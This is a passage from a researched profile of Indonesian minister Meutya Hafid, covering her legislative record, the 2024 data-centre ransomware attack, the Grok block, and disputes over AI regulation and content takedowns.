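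The new version cut the maximum prison sentence for online defamation from four years to two and made an exception for statements in the public interest. It also required digital platforms to protect children, which later gave Meutya's ministry a legal basis for its own rules.

Rights groups had wanted the DPR to remove the defamation offence, and they complained that legislators had held much of the discussion behind closed doors. The revision also created a new risk for government critics. It made spreading false statements that cause public unrest punishable by up to six years in prison, without making clear what counted as unrest.

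The Constitutional Court later agreed with some of these objections. In April 2025 it ruled that government institutions and companies can't bring complaints under the defamation clause, and that "unrest" means physical disorder, not arguments online. The revision improved on the old law, but the court had to fix wording that Commission I should have got right. That is disappointing for a chair who had promised in 2007 to campaign for journalists' safety.

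### Shireen Abu Akleh and the broadcasting bill

Meutya condemned the killing of Shireen Abu Akleh, a Palestinian-American correspondent for Al Jazeera who was shot dead on 11 May 2022 while covering an Israeli raid in Jenin, in the occupied West Bank. She cited her own captivity in Iraq. Al Jazeera had broadcast the appeals for her release.

In June, the UN human rights office concluded that Israeli forces had fired the shots. In September, the Israeli military acknowledged a "high possibility" that one of its soldiers had hit Abu Akleh by accident. Meutya's statement carried little political risk, because nearly all Indonesian politicians support the Palestinians. But her experience gave it more weight than other legislators could have given it.

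Two years later, Indonesian journalists were protesting against her commission's bill to revise the 2002 Broadcasting Law, which was partly meant to extend the law to digital platforms. A draft from March 2024 would have banned the "exclusive" broadcast of investigative journalism. It would also have let the Indonesian Broadcasting Commission settle disputes over broadcast journalism, although the Press Council already handled complaints about journalists' work.

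Nobody could clearly explain what "exclusive" meant. Read literally, the ban would have applied to any investigation shown by only one channel, including most investigations worth showing. The Press Council and journalists' associations rejected the draft in May, and reporters demonstrated outside the DPR.

Meutya replied that the commission did not intend to weaken the press. She said that the text was not final, that the government had not yet begun to discuss it, and that the commission would listen to suggestions. The draft was indeed still with the DPR's Legislation Body, which checks bills before formal debate.

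But the journalists were objecting to the wording, and officials could later have applied it regardless of anyone's good intentions. The commission she chaired had also produced the draft. If she opposed the ban, she could have said so plainly before the protests began. At the end of May the Legislation Body postponed its work on the bill, and the DPR's term ended without a vote.

### The data centre without a backup

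On 20 June 2024 ransomware locked the files at a temporary national data centre in Surabaya, which stored data for central and local government. Immigration systems failed, and long queues formed at airports. More than 200 government bodies lost services. The attackers, who called themselves Brain Cipher, demanded US$8 million, and the government refused to pay.

A week later, Commission I called in the communications minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, and the head of BSSN, Hinsa Siburian. Hinsa told the commission that about 98 percent of the data in the centre had no backup, and said the main problem was governance. Meutya replied that having no backup was "stupidity", not a governance problem.

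Budi Arie said the centre had offered backup facilities, but using them was optional and many agencies had not, often because they lacked money. He promised to make backups compulsory. His explanation shifted some of the blame to the agencies, but it also confirmed Meutya's point, since the ministry had made a basic precaution optional for the whole government.

Her questioning was effective because it was easy to understand and made officials admit in public how little they could recover. But it came after the damage. Commission I had supervised the ministry and BSSN throughout her term and examined their budgets every year, so its members had many chances to ask about backups earlier.

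The attackers released a decryption key in early July and apologised. Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan, the ministry's director general for informatics applications, resigned the next day. Budi Arie stayed in office until October, when Meutya succeeded him. Maruli Siahaan filled her DPR seat by interim replacement in February 2025.

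## How did she become minister, and what has she done in the office?

Meutya was one of the prospective ministers Prabowo Subianto interviewed at his house in South Jakarta in mid-October 2024, a few days before he became president. They had dealt with each other since October 2019, when he became defence minister and she became chair of Commission I, the committee that examined his budget and arms purchases.

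Meutya was never in a strong position to confront Prabowo. At his first hearing, in November 2019, he declined to discuss the details of the defence budget in public and offered to explain them in private. His party, Gerindra, belonged to the same governing coalition as Golkar, and in 2023 Golkar backed him for president. After he won, Golkar could expect several ministries, and Meutya's years on Commission I made her an obvious candidate for the digital ministry.

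On Sunday 20 October, his first day as president, Prabowo read out her name and title at the palace, Adam Rizal reported in the magazine InfoKomputer. He swore her in the next day. The Ministry of Communication and Informatics had become the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs. Meutya told reporters that the new name reflected how technology had changed and that communication would be digital from now on, according to the state news agency Antara. Four months after the data-centre attack, she called data security the ministry's homework. She also said digital tools could make government more efficient. Prabowo had also told her to fight online gambling.

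Both articles describe her as the first woman in the post. They share several sentences, so they probably count as one source, but the claim is right. All her predecessors since 2001, when the ministry took its modern form, were men.

### What Komdigi controls

Komdigi allocates radio frequencies, extends phone and internet coverage to remote regions, builds digital systems for other government bodies and runs much of the government's public communication. It also provides the secretariat of the Press Council.

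The ministry's most contested power is over what Indonesians can reach online. Without a court order, it can tell internet providers to block a website or app, and ask a platform to delete a post or hide it from users in Indonesia. Online services must also register with the ministry or risk being blocked. In July 2022, under an earlier minister, it blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the games store Steam for not registering, then restored access within days.

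Meutya has used the registration rule against the Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that runs Wikipedia. On 25 February 2026 Komdigi blocked the login page for Wikipedia and its sister projects because the foundation had not registered. Indonesians could still read the encyclopedia but couldn't sign in to edit it. In March the ministry temporarily blocked the projects' image library, and on 16 April the government threatened to block Wikipedia altogether within seven working days. Rights groups called the login block authoritarian. The rule gave Meutya grounds to act, but the login block penalised volunteer editors, who had no say in whether the foundation registered.

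For individual posts, Komdigi introduced a newer system, SAMAN, in 2025 under the Electronic Information and Transactions Law. It sends removal orders to platforms, which can be fined if they don't comply in time. The Southeast Asia Freedom of Expression Network (SAFEnet), an Indonesian digital-rights group, warned that SAMAN could encourage excessive censorship (Shabrina, 2025, *Komdigi's SAMAN system raises concerns over freedom of expression*). The worry is reasonable, because a platform that risks a fine only for leaving a post up will tend to remove doubtful cases.

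### The gambling arrests

Less than two weeks after Meutya took office, Jakarta police announced that they had arrested employees of her ministry, Komdigi, for allegedly protecting online gambling sites. The employees' job was to find and block such sites, but police said the group had left about 1,000 unblocked in exchange for roughly 8.5 million rupiah a month per site.

Meutya suspended 11 employees and promised to cooperate with the police. She had little choice given Prabowo's instruction, but she acted quickly. The alleged scheme started before she became minister, so it isn't evidence against her management.

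Suspending people did not remove the weakness they had allegedly exploited, which was that a few officials could decide which sites stayed off the blocklist and nobody outside the ministry could easily check their decisions. Online gambling has also proved hard to suppress. JawaPos reported in November 2026 that transactions had fallen by 12.9 percent, while Meutya was still pointing to the strength of the operators' networks.

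### Children under 16

In March 2025 Prabowo signed PP Tunas, a government regulation on protecting children online that Meutya's ministry had prepared. It requires platforms to assess the risks their services pose to children, check users' ages and obtain parents' consent. It also restricts the use of children's data for profiling.

Enforcement began a year later. In March 2026, Meutya announced that high-risk platforms would have to start deactivating the accounts of children under 16 from the 28th. The first group was YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, Threads, X, Bigo Live and Roblox. She cited pornography, bullying, fraud and addiction as her reasons, and said parents should not have to fight the platforms' algorithms alone.

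There are two main objections to the regulation. Teenagers can get round an age limit with a false birthday or a parent's account, so the rule may mostly affect those who are honest about their age. And a check strict enough to stop the others would require adults to prove their age too, with an identity document or a face scan, which is a lot to ask given Indonesia's record of data leaks. The harms Meutya listed are real, and platforms had done too little about them voluntarily, but how well the regulation works will depend on the age checks.

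She has since extended the argument to AI. In October 2026 she said children needed protection as the technology advanced, and Indonesia joined an international coalition on child safety, according to CNN Indonesia's *Menkomdigi Bicara Perlindungan Anak di Tengah Laju Perkembangan AI* (2026). By December she was also asking families to teach safe internet use, which suggests she doesn't expect the account ban alone to keep children safe.

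### Blocking Grok

On 10 January 2026 Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People had been using it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Meutya called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Her ministry also summoned representatives of X, the social network where many of the images circulated.

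Malaysia blocked Grok a day later. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X wrote to the ministry listing the steps it would take to prevent misuse. The ministry said it would block the chatbot again if it found further violations.

The block also stopped people from using Grok for harmless purposes, and anyone with a virtual private network could avoid it. A narrower order against image editing would have been fairer to harmless users, but only xAI could switch that feature off, and blocking the whole service gave the company a reason to act. The block is easier to defend than the action against Wikipedia's login page because it was short, it had a stated condition for ending, and the harm it addressed was serious.

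### Rules for artificial intelligence

Meutya presents AI as an economic opportunity that needs regulation. In April 2026 she said that adopting AI could add up to 3.67 percent to Indonesia's gross domestic product, according to a ministry press release carried by Antara.

At a business conference in Jakarta on 11 June, she argued that a country with 230 million internet users "must have its own regulations regarding AI". Antara's *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026) reports that her example was World App, which the government had blocked in 2025. The project behind the app, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's eyes to prove they are human. Meutya said it had misused public data, and that the government was surprised by how many Indonesians queued to exchange their scans for payment.

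The World App case shows why biometric data needs protection, but it is weaker evidence that Indonesia needs a separate AI law. The government blocked the app under existing rules, and the country's data protection law covers biometric data.

At about the same time, Meutya described a meeting with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and has since become one of the best-known people warning about the dangers of advanced AI. She cited the meeting to stress that regulation could reduce the risks, according to CNN Indonesia's *Menkomdigi Bertemu 'Bapak AI' Dunia, Ini yang Dibahas* (2026).

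#### Two regulations, several deadlines

Her ministry has drafted two presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and the other setting out a national roadmap for 2026 to 2029. The roadmap covers ten areas:

- food security
- health
- education
- economics and finance
- bureaucratic reform
- politics, law and security
- energy and the environment
- housing
- transport and infrastructure
- the arts and creative economy

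Its aim is economic growth through AI, "especially in the president's priority programs" (Widianto, 2026, *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs*). One of those programmes is Prabowo's US$15 billion free-meal scheme.

The regulations would set broad principles and leave each ministry to write detailed rules for its own sector. "We are not in a position to regulate the entire sector," Meutya said in June. This makes some sense, since the health ministry knows more about hospitals than Komdigi does. But the presidential regulations will change little until other ministries have written their own rules, which may take some of them years.

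The first stage is already late. In 2025 Nezar Patria, one of Meutya's two deputies, expected to send both drafts by the end of September to the State Secretariat, which prepares regulations for the president's signature. He expected to finish by the end of the year (The Jakarta Post, *AI regulations slated for this year amid talent, investment shortage*). By late October the government had moved the launch to early 2026 (Juwita, *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move*, 2025). The drafts reached the State Secretariat only by late June 2026, about nine months behind Nezar's schedule. On 17 July the government was still preparing the rules (CNN Indonesia, *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI*, 2026). It is unclear whether Prabowo has signed either draft since.

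When Indonesia launched a national AI centre in July 2025, well before the deadlines passed, experts warned that the government was promoting the technology faster than it was writing safeguards for users, according to *Slow regulation raises concerns over Indonesia's AI push* (Suhenda, 2025).

In October 2026 Meutya argued that Indonesia must set its own pace on AI. As a sovereign country, Indonesia needn't copy European or American rules on someone else's timetable. But the government set these deadlines itself and missed them, so the slow pace so far doesn't look like a choice.

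According to CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026), the ministry said in November that it was preparing regulation against cyberattacks by AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, and was working with the cyber agency BSSN. Officials have also said that the coming AI rules will address increasingly autonomous systems, as MLex's *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems* reported.

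#### American companies and the limits of a regulation

Large American technology companies have also put pressure on the government over the drafts, according to Juwita (2026) in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*. Abel Torres, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American business, publicly asked Indonesia to separate low-risk uses of AI from high-impact ones in fields such as health care and finance, to keep oversight proportionate, and to avoid detailed mandates that could hold back innovation.

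Meutya's plan for broad principles is already close to that last request. This doesn't prove that lobbying shaped it, because the ministry had planned to leave enforcement to sector rules since at least October 2025. The pressure may matter more when individual ministries write rules that could cost companies money. In September 2026 Meutya told the American chargé d'affaires, Joy Sakurai, that cooperation on AI must stay within Indonesia's national interest, according to RRI's *Indonesia Enhances AI Cooperation and Child Safety Online with United States* (2026). She was also seeking American cooperation, so she has reasons to avoid a quarrel.

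The Jakarta Post has objected that presidential regulations are not enough to govern AI. The objection is strong because a presidential regulation ranks below a law and, under Indonesian rules on legislation, can't create criminal offences. A later president could also replace it without asking the DPR. Its advantage is speed, since the DPR can take years to pass a law, but the delays have removed much of that advantage.

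### Deleted posts and a debate she did not attend

Objections to Komdigi's removal of political posts began well before the November 2026 dispute. SAFEnet and its allies in the Damai Coalition had demanded that Meutya stop arbitrary moderation after complaints against posts about trade talks with the United States and nickel mining in Raja Ampat, an archipelago known for its coral reefs. SAFEnet's *Stop Arbitrary Takedowns* described a surge in requests to remove criticism of how the country was governed.

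Meutya thought the platforms removed too little. On 4 March 2026 she led a surprise inspection of Meta's office in Jakarta. She said the electronic information law made the government responsible for protecting the public from misinformation and disinformation, according to Global Voices' *Indonesia and the politics of platform governance* (2026). Article 40, which she cited, instead concerns the misuse of electronic information that disturbs public order. That wording is vague enough to include false information, but it could also include much legitimate speech. Meta's head of public policy in Indonesia, Berni Moestafa, thanked her for the visit, as VOI's *Meta Promises to Improve Content Moderation on its Platform* reported.

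A month later the ministry had Instagram hide a post by Magdalene, an independent media outlet, from users in Indonesia, though people abroad could still read it. The post was about an acid attack on the human rights activist Andrie Yunus, allegedly by military intelligence officers. Instagram told users that it had "complied with a legal request" from the ministry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia's digital tightrope between safety and free speech* (2026). This is the most troubling of the documented cases because the post was journalism about alleged violence by state officers.

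#### The wildfire posts

In October 2026, forest and peatland fires spread across parts of Indonesia, and users said platforms were hiding or deleting their posts about them (Hanung, *Govt denies censoring wildfire posts on social media*, 2026). Meutya said the government had not asked any platform to take down information about the fires (Nugraha, *Menkomdigi Bantah Batasi Konten Karhutla*, 2026). She also urged the public to join her in pressing platforms to explain how they spread content (Metro TV, *Menkomdigi Tegaskan Pemerintah Tidak Batasi Informasi Karhutla di Ruang Digital*, 2026).

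SAFEnet and the media-monitoring group Remotivi then published their own count, which covered 127 posts that platforms had removed or restricted from April 2026 onwards. They attributed 94 of these, or 74 percent, to requests from Komdigi. The platforms had acted on the other 33 under their own rules. X accounted for 56 posts and Threads for 43, of which 25 were hidden only from users with an Indonesian internet address, according to Prayoga (2026), in *94 Konten Kritis Dihapus atas Permintaan Komdigi, Ini Temuan Remotivi dan SAFEnet*.

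The count is good evidence of a pattern, but it doesn't reliably show how large the pattern is. Groups that look for censorship will find the posts whose authors complain, so the ministry's share of all removals in Indonesia could be far below 74 percent, and the total number of critical posts it has had removed could be far above 94. The count also doesn't prove that Meutya's denial was false, because the platforms may have restricted the posts about the fires, which were some of the 127, by themselves.

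Komdigi's records could settle the matter. On 13 November Mediodecci Lustarini, a senior official in the directorate general that supervises online content, welcomed the monitoring as part of democracy and offered to compare the groups' list with the ministry's records. The ministry had not yet found a match, but its requests go through an electronic system and can be traced, according to *Ramai Pembatasan Konten Kritik, Komdigi Ajak SAFEnet dan Remotivi Cocokkan Data* (Alfianto, 2026).

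#### The empty place at the debate

SAFEnet's executive director, Nenden Sekar Arum, challenged Meutya to a public debate on 17 November in a park opposite the presidential palace. She did so as technology minister in a "shadow cabinet" of government critics. Some online commenters predicted that Meutya wouldn't dare to come. Others brought up her past as a journalist, and one wrote that she had once given a voice to the voiceless and was now silencing people who spoke (Prayoga, 2026, *Komdigi Kerap Takedown Konten Kritis Warga, Meutya Hafid Ditantang Debat Terbuka*).

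Meutya did not attend or reply. The activists marched to her ministry with a banner declaring it "suspended" on citizens' orders for violating the constitution, mimicking the notices that platforms send to users. There, Nenden challenged her to a debate again and let Komdigi choose the date. *SAFEnet Kembali Tantang Meutya Hafid Debat, Tanggal Ditentukan Komdigi* (Dewi, 2026) reports that SAFEnet also complained that the ministry's idea of "unsettling" content could be used to silence critics while gambling, online loans and hoaxes stayed up. SAFEnet said that threats against critical accounts had risen that month, as had doxing, which means publishing someone's private details to intimidate them, but it did not show that the government was behind this.

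The groups made seven demands, starting with an end to arbitrary moderation of critical speech. They also wanted more transparency and a way to appeal (Prayoga, 2026, *Tujuh Tuntutan Masyarakat Sipil untuk Komdigi, dari Transparansi hingga Mekanisme Banding*).

Fifi Aleyda Yahya, the ministry's director general for public communication and media and also a former Metro TV presenter, responded for the ministry. She said the government's job was to serve and listen to the public, not debate it. Anyone who objected to a removal could send the ministry data and documents, and it would review the case and ask the platform for an explanation (Prayoga, 2026, *Komdigi Ungkap Alasan Meutya Hafid Tak Hadiri Tantangan Debat SAFEnet*).

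Fifi's alternative to a debate puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Users usually learn that Komdigi reported their post only if the platform tells them, whereas Komdigi, by Mediodecci's account, can look up its own requests. Meutya did not have to accept a debate on her critics' terms, and a shouting match outside the palace might not have informed anyone, but Komdigi could still publish a list of its requests with the legal reason for each.
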